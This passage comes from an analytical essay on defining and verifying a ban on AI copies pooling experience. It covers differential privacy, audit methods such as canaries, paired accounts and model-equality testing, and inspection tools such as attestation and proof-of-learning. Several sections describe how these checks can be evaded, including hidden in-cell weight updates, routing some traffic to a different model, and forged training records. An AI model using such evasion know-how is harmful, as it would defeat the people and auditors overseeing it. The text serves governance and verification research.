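Noninterference has a more flexible form that allows influence only through named channels. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages. Text from the private side may reach the network only through the encryption unit or a bypass for addresses, so an action on the private side may affect the network side only if one of those components acts in between.

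A ban on pooling could adopt this structure. One copy's session could affect other copies only after a review, so the engineer's correction would be legal. But Cursor already tests every version of Composer before release, so its five-hourly updates would arguably count as reviewed too. Rushby says that specifying what the components in the channel must do is a separate problem. For a ban on pooling, it is most of the problem, because a review that lets a trillion changed weights through does little to limit what copies learn from each other.

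### Limiting the amount of influence

A rule could instead allow some influence and cap it. The best-developed mathematics for this is differential privacy, which statisticians and computer scientists use to publish findings about a group without exposing its members. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it that turns a dataset into an output, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ in one row. Then M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set T of possible outputs,

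Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ T]

For a ban on pooling, a row would be everything one copy experienced, and the output would be the new model. Vadhan gives 0.1 as a typical value of ε. Since e^0.1 is about 1.11, changing one copy's experience could raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11, for instance from 10% to about 11%. If ε were 0, the change could not affect any probability, so the copy would have no influence on the new model.

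Developers meet the condition by adding random noise. Suppose 10,000 copies have visited the supplier's website, and the developer wants to know what share of them had the site reject a date written with slashes. One copy can change the true share by at most 0.01 percentage points. The standard method adds noise with a typical size of 1/(εn), where n is the number of copies, which here is 0.1 percentage points. That is ten times one copy's effect, so it hides any single copy's report. But the published figure will still be within 0.3 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time, so the developer learns almost exactly how often the website rejects slashes.

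Dwork and Roth describe the aim of differential privacy as learning nothing about an individual while learning useful information about a population. In their example, a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may rise as a result, but the study has not violated the smoker's privacy, because it would have reached the same conclusion without that person's records. A ban on pooling has almost the opposite aim, because it is meant to prevent copies from learning what their experiences have in common, and differential privacy allows that kind of learning.

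The lecture slides *Differential Privacy* note that the limit for a group of k rows is kε. At ε = 0.1, 100 copies together can shift a probability by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. Something the model would otherwise do once in 25,000 answers could become what it does most of the time. The limits also add up over repeated releases. If one user's sessions contribute to four releases a day, each with ε = 0.1, the user's total reaches 10 after 25 days.

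Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, shows this in practice. Google trained it with differential privacy, counting each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one row and setting ε at no more than 2 (Sinha and McKenna, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally supply one that appears in many. The noise added for privacy weakened the model, which performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

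Google also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised training text by giving it 50 tokens from a document and checking whether it produced the next 50, and found no detectable memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the test probably missed the sequences most likely to have been memorised. They accept that Google's result is consistent with the formal guarantee, which protects one record at a time. The guarantee also doesn't cover some parts of the system. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the model splits text into tokens with the same "non-private tokenizer" as earlier Google models.

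Differential privacy does have two advantages for a ban. First, it solves the problem of derived data. Gaboardi explains in another lecture, titled *Differential Privacy*, that anything computed from a differentially private output keeps the same limit. If a developer generates practice problems with a procedure that meets the limit, a model trained on those problems meets it too, as long as the developer doesn't go back to the original sessions. Second, it addresses part of Patel's worry about backdoors, since one malicious user can do little to a model with a small ε, though the limit weakens to e^10 for an attacker with 100 accounts.

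It would also block lessons that only one or two copies had a chance to learn. This is a real restriction on pooling, because a large fleet gains most over a single person from rare events. But it would block corrections too. If the engineer changes the prompt because of one complaint, the session behind it has raised the probability of the change from 0 to 1, which no finite ε allows.

A stricter version would cap the combined influence of all the copies. Holding 10,000 copies to a combined limit of 0.1 would require an ε of 0.00001 for each copy. In the website example, the noise would then have a typical size of 10, while the share being measured must lie between 0 and 1. Vadhan notes that the definition is no longer useful once ε falls below 1/n. A combined limit of 5 would reduce the noise to about 0.2, low enough to distinguish a rule that nearly always holds from one that rarely does,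 but each further question would use up more of the limit. A cap on the total could therefore allow a handful of rough findings, but it would rule out almost everything a developer wants from retraining.

### What counts as one copy?

Someone has to decide whose influence counts as one unit, whether a rule limits influence or forbids it. Privacy researchers have already faced this problem. Sinha and McKenna write that the choice of unit helps determine what a trained model can learn. Google used the sequence as the unit for VaultGemma because its training text came from mixed sources, but Sinha and McKenna say that counting by user would be better where the data can be matched to users.

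An agent might split a large job into a thousand sessions and run them in parallel. If each session counts as a copy, complete isolation would stop the agent from combining the results. The rule could allow sharing during a job as long as nothing is kept after it ends, but some jobs may run for months. Applying differential privacy to each session separately would not meaningfully protect the job as a whole, because a thousand sessions at ε = 0.1 could together change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^100.

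If the whole agent counts as one copy, it may learn from all its sessions. With a thousand sessions running at once, it gathers a thousand hours of experience every hour and passes the 80,000 hours of a forty-year career in a little over three days. This doesn't break the ban, because no other copy has taught it anything, but its experience is now beyond the human range. A developer could even run its entire service as a single agent with millions of sessions.

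Organisations raise the same question on a larger scale. There is a reasonable case for treating a company as one learner, because its employees already share experience through manuals, training courses and meetings, and its confidentiality rules usually follow the company's boundary. Goguen and Meseguer's mathematical definition of isolation also allows this, since it applies to any group of users and places no limit on what members share with one another.

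An adapter that seems harmless for a small customer can exceed the human limit for a large one. If a retail chain gives a copy to each of 50,000 employees for an eight-hour day, one adapter trained on all their work can absorb 400,000 hours of experience a day, or five full careers, and would pass the limit on the first morning. A company might also call itself one customer while reselling the model to thousands of small businesses. The developer could count as a customer too, since it is an organisation with its own staff and copies.

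A cap on the number of people would help, though any number would be arbitrary. Even the team of twelve gathers 96 hours of experience per working day, so it would reach 80,000 hours in a little over three years. Much of that experience would be repetitive, so the total overstates what the copies would have learned. Still, only giving each person's copies a separate memory and limiting how many run at once reliably keeps a copy within one person's experience.

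### The verdicts, and the least bad wording

The table compares the four kinds of rule with what a supporter of human-bounded AI would probably want. It assumes that the rule about session data lets customers learn from their own records, and that the capped rule sets ε = 0.1 for each learner.

| Case | Desired result | No weight updates from use | No use of others' session data | No influence | Capped influence |
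|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining | Forbid | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows, with noise |
| Five-hourly updates | Forbid | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows with noise, until repeated releases use up the allowance |
| Adapter for one customer | Allow if the customer is small | Forbids | Allows | Allows if the customer counts as one learner | Allows if the customer counts as one learner |
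| Memory shared by one team | Allow | Allows | Allows | Allows if the team counts as one learner | Allows if the team counts as one learner |
| Engineer's prompt correction | Allow | Allows | Forbids, unless staff may read logs | Forbids | Forbids a correction based on one session |
| Synthetic data from sessions | Forbid | Unclear | Forbids only if derived data count | Forbids | Allows if the data came from a noisy procedure |
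| Advice collected from the web | Allow unless the developer arranged it | Allows | Depends on the exemption for public pages | Allows if the web is outside the system | Allows if the web is outside the system |

None of the four gets every case right. Capped influence does worst on the cases that matter most, because it allows the large-scale retraining that the ban exists to stop. The most promising combination starts from the ban on influence, defines a learner, and adds a gate for changes that a person can understand:

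> No operator may let one learner's sessions cause a lasting change in how a model behaves for another learner, whether through weights, stored text, tools or anything derived from the sessions. A learner is one person, or a team of up to twelve people who work together for one employer, together with all the AI copies that serve them. An operator may still make a change that a named employee has read in full, understood and approved. It may also train on public web pages, except pages it arranged for copies to publish.

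This wording gives the desired result in all seven cases. It forbids quarterly retraining, because nobody can read and understand a change to billions of weights, and allows the engineer's one-line correction. A small firm may use the adapter, but the retail chain would need a separate one for each team.

The rule could still be abused. An employee who spent three seconds on each note could approve 10,000 notes in a little over eight hours, making a memory shared by the whole fleet legal. Requiring the employee to understand each note would help only if someone checked that they did, and a firm limit on the number of notes would amount to a quota. The rule also doesn't cover what a model learned before release.

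## What can an outside auditor detect?

An outside auditor can open accounts, question the model and compare its answers, but can't see the developer's weights, logs or memory stores. To test whether one customer's sessions change what another customer gets, the auditor has to enter something distinctive through one account and look for it through another. This test works well for shared notes, less well for text used in training, and poorly for skills.

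### Two accounts and a coin flip

The simplest experiment is the paired-account test. The auditor opens two accounts with different names, payment cards and network addresses. In the first, the auditor teaches a copy an invented fact, for instance that the ferry to a made-up island leaves from pier 7. Later, the auditor asks a copy in the second account which pier the ferry uses.

A correct answer could be a lucky guess, so each fact needs a control. The auditor writes two versions of the fact, pier 7 and pier 4, and flips a coin to decide which one to teach. The other version stays out of every account until the final question, which offers both. If nothing passes between the accounts, the second copy will pick the taught version about half the time. With 20 such facts, it would pick 16 or more taught versions by luck about once in 170 tests, and all 20 about once in a million. Noninterference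 calls for comparing a run with the first account's input to a run without it, and the coin flip replaces that comparison.

Each fact must stay off the web, where a copy with a search tool could find it. The auditor can use each fact only once, because asking the question puts both versions into the second account's records. The timing of the question also matters, because a shared note could arrive within minutes, an update like Cursor's within a day, and a retrained version only after months.

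The auditor should also put some of the questions to a new copy in the first account, with its memory feature on. If that copy can't recall the facts either, a failure in the second account is uninformative, because the question may be at fault. *ContextLeak* (2025) measures how well an outsider can detect an example hidden in a model's prompt, and reports that the wording of the query affects the result. One of the more reliable methods was to give the model the planted input and leave the output blank.

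Researchers have run similar tests on memory systems. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes planting private facts about simulated users in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-completed loan application called form.txt, and checking whether the facts reach another user's memory store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the MemLeak experiment, in which one user's information reached others because a search of a shared store returned everyone's entries. Splitting the store by user stopped the leak, as did checking who owned each entry. Researchers who build the system can inspect the stores, but an outside auditor sees only answers and would miss a shared note that the test questions never bring up.

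### The audit of prompt caches

The largest commercial test of this kind looked for shared caches. Many providers save the intermediate calculations for a recent prompt so they can more quickly process another prompt with the same opening. If two customers share a cache, one customer's prompt can speed up the other's.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, so an accidental match was practically impossible. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the delay before the first token of the reply. Gu and colleagues collected 250 of these timings and 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. They ran the test first within a single account, then between two accounts in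 one organisation, and finally between two unconnected accounts.

In September and October 2024, the audit found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unconnected customers. Each test cost less than $10. At least five providers made changes after hearing the results. For the chat models of OpenAI and Anthropic, the audit found the same level of sharing that the companies had documented, which is good evidence that the method works. But it missed DeepSeek's cache because DeepSeek answered cached prompts no faster than new ones. The company's usage figures confirmed that the cache existed.

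*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) repeated the exercise in late 2025 with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. All three kept their direct customers' caches separate, but shared caches between customers who came through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers under its own credentials. At Groq, usage figures showed that one OpenRouter customer's prompts consistently produced cache hits for another. At OpenAI, this happened with 4.8% of requests. The providers treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation, and the sharing stopped when customers supplied their own credentials.

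A shared cache makes replies faster, but the model learns nothing from it, so it isn't pooling. The gateway result still matters for a ban, because a provider that set the boundaries of a memory feature the same way would treat everyone who came through a reseller as one learner. An auditor should therefore test through resellers as well as directly.

### Canaries

Training is harder to detect than a shared note, because one fact from one account is a tiny part of a training set. The auditor can improve the odds of detection by planting many canaries, which are unique random strings that show a developer used the data if they appear later.

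An auditor could generate 1,000 pairs of random strings and flip a coin for each pair to choose which string to plant in conversations with the model, keeping the other offline. When the next version comes out, the auditor would check which string in each pair the model assigns a higher probability. Some providers make this easy by reporting log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token.

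If the developer didn't use the conversations, each comparison is a fair coin toss. The model should prefer the planted string in about 500 of the 1,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 16. A count of 560 is almost four standard deviations above 500, and the probability of getting at least that many by chance is below 1 in 10,000.

Detection also depends on how much the model retains. If it has learned a fraction f of the planted strings and guesses on the rest, the expected count is 500 + 500f, so a count of 560 corresponds to learning 12% of them. If it has learned only 1%, the expected count is 505, which is indistinguishable from luck. To detect that 1% as convincingly as the 12%, the auditor would need about 144,000 pairs.

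Models tend to memorize strings that are repeated in their training data. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) tested the 176-billion-weight model BLOOM-176B for hashes (random-looking codes) that were already in its training data. They could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted invented sentences in books and trained a 1.3-billion-weight model on those books. Their tests detected long sequences repeated many times with an AUC of 0.75. AUC is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a random piece of training text than to a random piece of unused text, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

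Repetition also makes canaries easier to remove, because developers routinely delete duplicates from training data. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025), a single pass of a standard filter removed about half of the identical copies of a planted 100-word text. The paper proposes describing one invented fact in many differently worded documents instead. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests planting near-copies rather than exact ones, but says a determined developer could still find ways to remove them.

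If a developer has a model rewrite sessions as practice problems, the rewriting will usually remove any random string in the sessions, even if the developer isn't trying to remove it. An invented fact could survive, but only if the practice problems still mentioned it.

### Why the auditor has to plant something

It would be more convenient for an auditor to test whether the model trained on an ordinary conversation from last year. This kind of test, called membership inference, relies on models usually assigning slightly higher probability to text they have trained on.

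Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that a membership inference test can't support an accusation that a developer trained on a particular text. An accuser needs to know how often the test would give a positive result for a developer that had never used the text. That depends on how the model would have behaved without the text, and an outsider can't retrain a large commercial model to find out.

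The obvious substitutes for retraining fail. Someone could compare the disputed text with newer text that the model can't have seen, but the model may assign the newer text a lower probability just because it mentions newer events. Unpublished drafts are a closer match, but publishing a text affects what other people write, and the model may have been trained on that writing. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have learned the name from Wikipedia and fan pages.

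Random canaries avoid both problems. Zhang and colleagues prove that if someone draws a string at random from N candidates, a model that never trained on it has at most a k/N chance of ranking it among the k most probable candidates. If the string comes from a million candidates and the auditor flags any model that ranks it in the top 100, a model that never trained on it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flagged, however the developer built it. The proof requires that planting the string has no effect on the rest of the training data. This is plausible for gibberish in a private chat, but less so for a useful tip that other people might repeat.

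Attacks on ordinary text have improved, but mainly under favourable conditions. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to see how they behaved with and without particular texts in their training data. Even so, their attack stayed below an AUC of 0.7 on models trained in the usual way, and reached only 0.553 on the largest, with about a billion weights. On *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), a benchmark that carefully matches used and unused texts from several stages of training, the best attack reached an AUC of 0.68.

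Training texts are easier to detect in fine-tuned models, because developers often train these models several times on a small dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares a model's token probabilities with those of the version before fine-tuning. On the small model GPT-2, this method identified 66.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it identified 14.0%. Adapters made detection much harder. On a set of news articles, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 82.6% with full fine-tuning to 1.5% with an adapter, hardly better than guessing. Ilić and colleagues could measure these error rates because they knew which texts they had used, but an auditor can't do so when the training set is secret.

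A weak attack becomes much more useful when the auditor has planted the text. If planted strings were as easy to detect as the benchmark's texts, an AUC of 0.68 would mean that about 680 of 1,000 scored higher than their unplanted twins, which would be overwhelming evidence.

### Habits and skills

Text canaries are of little use for detecting live training like Cursor's, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for what it does and doesn't teach it to reproduce what users typed. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz confirmed this at Google in *Behavioral Canaries* (2026). Random strings planted in documents gave an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

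Chen and colleagues proposed planting a habit in the model instead. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and, when the marker is present, favours answers that include an odd flourish, such as a row of emoji or a signature in capital letters. If the developer trains on these sessions, the model should later be slightly more likely to produce the flourish when it sees the marker. To test this, they trained 50 models on sessions that included the marked documents and 50 on similar sessions without them. When 1% of the training sessions included the documents, they correctly identified 67% of the models trained on them and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The signal disappeared when the documents appeared in less than 0.1% of the sessions.

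These error rates would be a serious problem for a regulator. If one developer in 20 were breaking the rule, only about a quarter of the accusations would be correct. Supplying 1% of the training data can also be hard for an auditor. For the training set of about 31,000 sessions that Chen and colleagues cite, the auditor would need 310 sessions, which is manageable. But Cursor uses billions of tokens for each update, so an auditor would have to supply at least ten million tokens every five hours.

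The experiment also tested a different promise from a ban on pooling. Its compliant models were still trained on users' questions and ratings, and left out only the documents. A ban on pooling would prohibit that training too, and to detect it an auditor would have to put the marker in the question.

An auditor could test whether useful skills pass between copies by inventing 200 small programming libraries, each with its own quirk. Copies in one group of accounts would practise on a randomly chosen half until they found the workarounds. Copies in unconnected accounts would then try tasks with all 200. If they succeeded about half the time, the difference in success rate between the two halves would have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so a gap would have to be about 26 points for the odds of it arising by chance to be 1 in 10,000. Detecting a gain of only four points, like the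 one Hu and colleagues measured from shared memory on web tasks, would require more than 4,000 libraries in each half. No one appears to have run such a test on a commercial model.

### Has the model changed?

A rule requiring developers to freeze their models would be easier for outsiders to check, because they would only need to detect a change. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sample answers to the same prompts from a reference model and from the service under test. If the two are the same model, answers from different sources should resemble each other as closely as answers from one source do. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test caught a median of 77.4% of alterations, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also caught fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts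 came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that answers from 11 of them differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released.

Continuous monitoring has since become very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for over four months and recorded the log-probabilities of each reply's first token. At one OpenAI model's prices, this costs about 14 cents per service per year. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, though it was weaker at detecting changes made with adapters. In the field it found 37 suspected changes. Two of the companies involved replied that they couldn't share details.

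*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes in a model from its text output alone. It doesn't need log-probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter. The method looks for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, since a tiny change in the weights will break the tie. It reached an AUC of 0.87 in detecting a single step of fine-tuning. Over 23 days it found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services, and one of them matched a public notice that the provider had replaced the model.

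None of these tests can show why a model changed. A new system prompt or different hardware can also alter the output. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own sampling settings and software, usually without documenting them, so a service can differ from an auditor's reference copy even when the weights are identical.

Passing the tests doesn't prove compliance either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that a match covers only the samples tested. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), equality testing did no better than chance when a provider secretly answered 20% of requests with a different model. A developer could hide a pooled model in the same way, by giving it a fifth of the traffic. If copies share notes instead, their weights never change, so an auditor who sends the letter "x" from a blank account will see nothing unusual.

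Monitoring is therefore most useful as an alarm. When a service changes, the auditor can check whether the new version prefers the planted strings.

### Interpreting the results

If the model reproduces a planted string, the developer has almost certainly trained on the auditor's conversations, but that may be legal. Under a rule that allows retraining with users' consent, the auditor would have to plant one set of strings in accounts that have opted out of training and another set in accounts that haven't. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) found an opt-out from model training in 18 of 29 AI products. If the model reproduced a string from the opted-out accounts, that would show that the developer had broken its promise. Finding only strings from the other accounts would be consistent with permitted retraining.

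Staff corrections raise a similar problem. If an auditor teaches one copy the workaround for a real fault and all the copies later use it, an engineer may have read the conversation and approved the fix. This explanation is less likely for a random string, since no engineer has a reason to pass on gibberish. But ordinary quality filters are also more likely to remove gibberish than a useful tip.

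A negative result is much weaker evidence. The developer may have dropped the strings as junk, paraphrased the conversations, or saved them for a version due next year. It may also have passed on a skill without the text. Dubiński and colleagues' student model got better at counting letters from answers that never mentioned counting. With 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 560, a developer whose model had retained 1% of the planted strings would pass the audit more than 999 times in 1,000.

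A developer that expected an audit could also exclude suspicious accounts from the data it pools. New accounts that send hundreds of random strings would be easy to spot. An auditor could make the test harder to spot by recruiting existing customers and asking each to include a few invented facts in their normal work.

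## What can an inspector inside the company verify?

An inspector with a right of entry can examine the weights, logs and memory stores that an outside auditor never sees. The inspector has to find out whether the company's account of its work is true and whether it omits any work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis of agreements between states on these two tasks. It describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own. Three use equipment: security features inside AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

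Their methods are meant for large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. The methods could verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because breaking the rule with the last few percent might take very little computing. A ban on pooling would have to cover all of the training data and the notes that copies share.

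### Records of where the data came from

The inspector would probably first ask what the model trained on. A data-provenance record lists each dataset, its source and the training runs that used it. The record can also include a hash of each dataset, which is a short string computed from the file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, so the inspector can detect whether the company later swapped the dataset. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that creates such a record automatically. An engineer submits a dataset, a model and the training settings, and the platform runs the training and returns the model with a signed record of all the hashes. Anyone who later receives the dataset can check that it is the one the platform used. The platform is a proof of concept for models that classify or predict from tables and images, not for large language models.

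A hash identifies a file but doesn't show where its contents came from. Suppose a folder labelled "coding exercises" holds problems that a program wrote from last month's user sessions. The folder's hash and signature would still be valid. The inspector could search the training set for passages that also appear in session logs, but this would only catch a developer that retrained directly on chats. To trace the exercises, the inspector would have to find the program that wrote them and establish what it had read, which depends on someone having recorded each step truthfully.

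### Comparing the served weights with the approved ones

If the rule required a developer to freeze its model between approved versions, the inspector could compare a hash of the approved weights with a hash of the weights in use. This is possible today. At a gigabyte per second, hashing a terabyte takes about 17 minutes. But the inspector has to hash the weights that produce users' answers, because these can differ from the approved file.

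*In-Cell Learning* shows how far apart the two can be. Developers often release a model in compressed form, with each weight stored as a 4-bit code. The code picks one of 16 levels, and a scale shared by a block of weights turns the level into a number. Each level stands for a range of values. If neighbouring levels fall at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, everything between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2. The server can then use 0.23 while the file still holds the code for 0.2, and anyone who rounds 0.23 gets the original code back. The method trains only within this slack:

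served weight = ŵ + m·t

Here ŵ is the released value, m is the distance to the nearer edge of the range (less a small safety margin), and t is a number between −1 and 1 that training adjusts. If we ignore the margin, ŵ = 0.2, m = 0.05 and t = 0.6 in the example. Since t can't reach 1 or −1, training can't push the weight out of its range.

On published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models, this method added 83–99% of a collection of real facts to the served weights. Re-quantizing these weights (rounding them back to 4 bits with the original scales) returned the released code for every weight that the method was allowed to change, in tests of up to 24 billion weights. The updated models also answered 78–88% of the questions about obscure facts that the released model could not. The guarantee failed only twice, when a long series of updates pushed a single weight out of its range.

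The researchers wanted developers to be able to update a model without losing the certified version, and they say that version's test results don't carry over to the updated one. But an inspector can't detect the update by hashing the published file, which is unchanged, or by checking whether the running weights round to the published codes, because they still do. The new facts are in a separate update file of 0.1–0.4 gigabytes for models with 27–31 billion weights. The inspector therefore has to hash the full-precision weights in the servers' memory and any adapter or update file that the serving software loads.

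A hash also can't reveal changes to anything it leaves out. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) give an AI agent an identity hash that covers its mandate, its prohibitions and the limits of its authority. They exclude its memory, weights and skills so that it can keep learning without changing its identity. This design is sensible for keeping an agent within its permissions, but the hash would stay the same even if the agent absorbed the experience of every other copy.

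### Attestation and new hardware

The inspector also needs a trustworthy way to read the servers' memory, because the company's own software could report the approved hash even if the server was running something else. With attestation, the chip itself signs a statement about the program and weights it has loaded. Baker and colleagues report that NVIDIA, Google and others have implemented or announced confidential computing, which combines such signatures with encryption. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests confidentially.

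The security record of such features is poor. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in its and AMD's protective technologies in 2024. Flaws in the chip itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million data-centre chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

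*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger design called flexHEG. A second, simpler processor would sit between each AI chip and the outside world, with both in an enclosure that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. This guarantee processor could read all the data and instructions going in and out, sign statements about them, and combine the statements from thousands of chips into one claim, for example that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computation. It could also block work that broke a rule, and stop the chip if the owner missed a regular firmware update.

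For a ban on pooling, such a processor could record every set of weights and every update file that a chip loaded, making it much harder for a company to use undeclared ones. But nobody has built the full system. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though early ones may be less secure and support only simpler rules. The processor would also need the same provenance records as before to identify which data came from another learner's sessions.

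### Proving what a training run used

If the served weights match the final weights of a declared training run, the inspector then has to check that the run used only the declared data. In a proof-of-learning scheme, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records the data used between each checkpoint and the next. The inspector picks an interval, repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint and sees whether the result is close to the later one. It won't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small numerical differences.

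*SciCheck* (2026), which describes a newer system for checking training runs, notes that later researchers found ways to forge these records with less computation than honest training takes. A forger already has the finished weights and only needs a plausible training history that ends with them. Published attacks start from supposedly random weights chosen to lie near the finished ones, construct data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, or join the records of two different runs.

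Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed defences against these attacks. One makes the developer derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a single seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to d_a are the training examples, ∘ joins strings, and r is a short random number that the developer chooses. If the developer later changes even one example in the declared dataset, the seed changes, and so does the order in which the model should have seen the examples. The saved checkpoints then no longer fit that order.

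The inspector can test the fit because models briefly remember what they have just read. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

M(d, W) = (average error on unseen text) − (error on d)

On average, this is highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on d, and then fades. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated training.

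Undeclared additions to the training data are harder to catch, and a developer that secretly pooled its copies' experience would be making such additions. The memorization test fails because the inspector can only test examples that the developer has disclosed. Repeating the training works if the inspector picks the right interval. Choi and colleagues trained a model with 124 million weights in 18 intervals and added undeclared computer code, equal to 5% of the declared data, to one of them. The weights moved unusually far in that interval, and repeating it exposed the addition. They warn that the method would miss a modest amount of data added in only a few intervals.

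A developer could spread the additions over more intervals to avoid a visible jump, but a random check would then be more likely to hit one of them. If a run has 1,000 intervals and 100 contain undeclared session data, an inspector who repeats 20 at random has an 88% chance of hitting at least one. If only 10 contain such data, the chance is 18%. These figures assume that repeating an interval always reveals any undeclared data in it.

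The method's second gap matters more for pooling. Choi and colleagues say the method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist until the model produces them. Developers now use reinforcement learning in ordinary training before release, as Cursor did for Composer 2, so rewards drawn from users' sessions could enter at that stage without the check finding them.

Newer schemes extend training replay. *OVIG* (2026) covers adapters as well as whole models and allows for differences between types of hardware. The developer must commit to its evidence before learning which intervals of training the inspector will check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that records hashes of the values passed between blocks of a model's layers during fine-tuning. A customer can later choose one block, and a protected part of a processor recomputes only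 that block.

### Recomputing sampled answers

An inspector can also work backwards from the answers users received. Language models choose words partly at random, so an honest rerun would normally give a different answer. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of this variation by having the provider share its random seed. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score ℓᵢ. Common serving software adds random noise and picks the token with the highest total:

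zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The temperature T sets how random the answers are, and the seed fixes each noise value gᵢ. The inspector feeds the prompt and the recorded answer through a trusted copy of the approved model and checks whether the copy would have picked the same tokens. More than 98% of the tokens match when the provider has been honest. The rest differ because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together.

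This check distinguished a model from its own 4-bit version almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It may also catch in-cell learning, which likewise moves each weight by no more than a rounding error, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test that. The check needs no new hardware, and it takes less computing time than producing the answer, because a model can process a finished text several times faster than it can write one.

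Random sampling works well when violations are common. If a developer secretly answered 20% of requests with a pooled model, a sample of 50 answers would include at least one from that model more than 99.99% of the time. If it did so for one request in a thousand, a sample of 300 would include one only 26% of the time. The inspector has to draw the sample from a complete list of requests, because otherwise the company could leave out the ones it wanted to hide.

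The method could also help the inspector find shared notes. To recompute an answer, the inspector needs everything in the model's context, including the system prompt and any notes added by a search program. If the company withholds a note that changed the answer, the approved model will probably pick different tokens in the inspector's rerun. This gives the company a reason to disclose the notes, and the inspector can then ask who wrote them.

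### Looking for undeclared training

A developer could also secretly train a second model on users' sessions, without serving it to anyone, and have it write practice problems. The developer could then record those problems in the provenance record as ordinary synthetic data. To find such a training run, the inspector has to compare the computing time the company's chips used with the time its declared work required.

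Power meters are an obvious tool because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe the power a chip draws as

P = r·F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes, and P₀ is overhead such as cooling. The meter shows only P. The same reading could mean a few costly operations or many cheap ones, and the operator controls which. From measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a power reading alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format.) With the strictest additional checks they considered, this fell to 0.059. If that fraction held for a cluster of 10,000 chips, the hidden work could still equal the full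 output of 590 of them, which would be enough for a good deal of fine-tuning.

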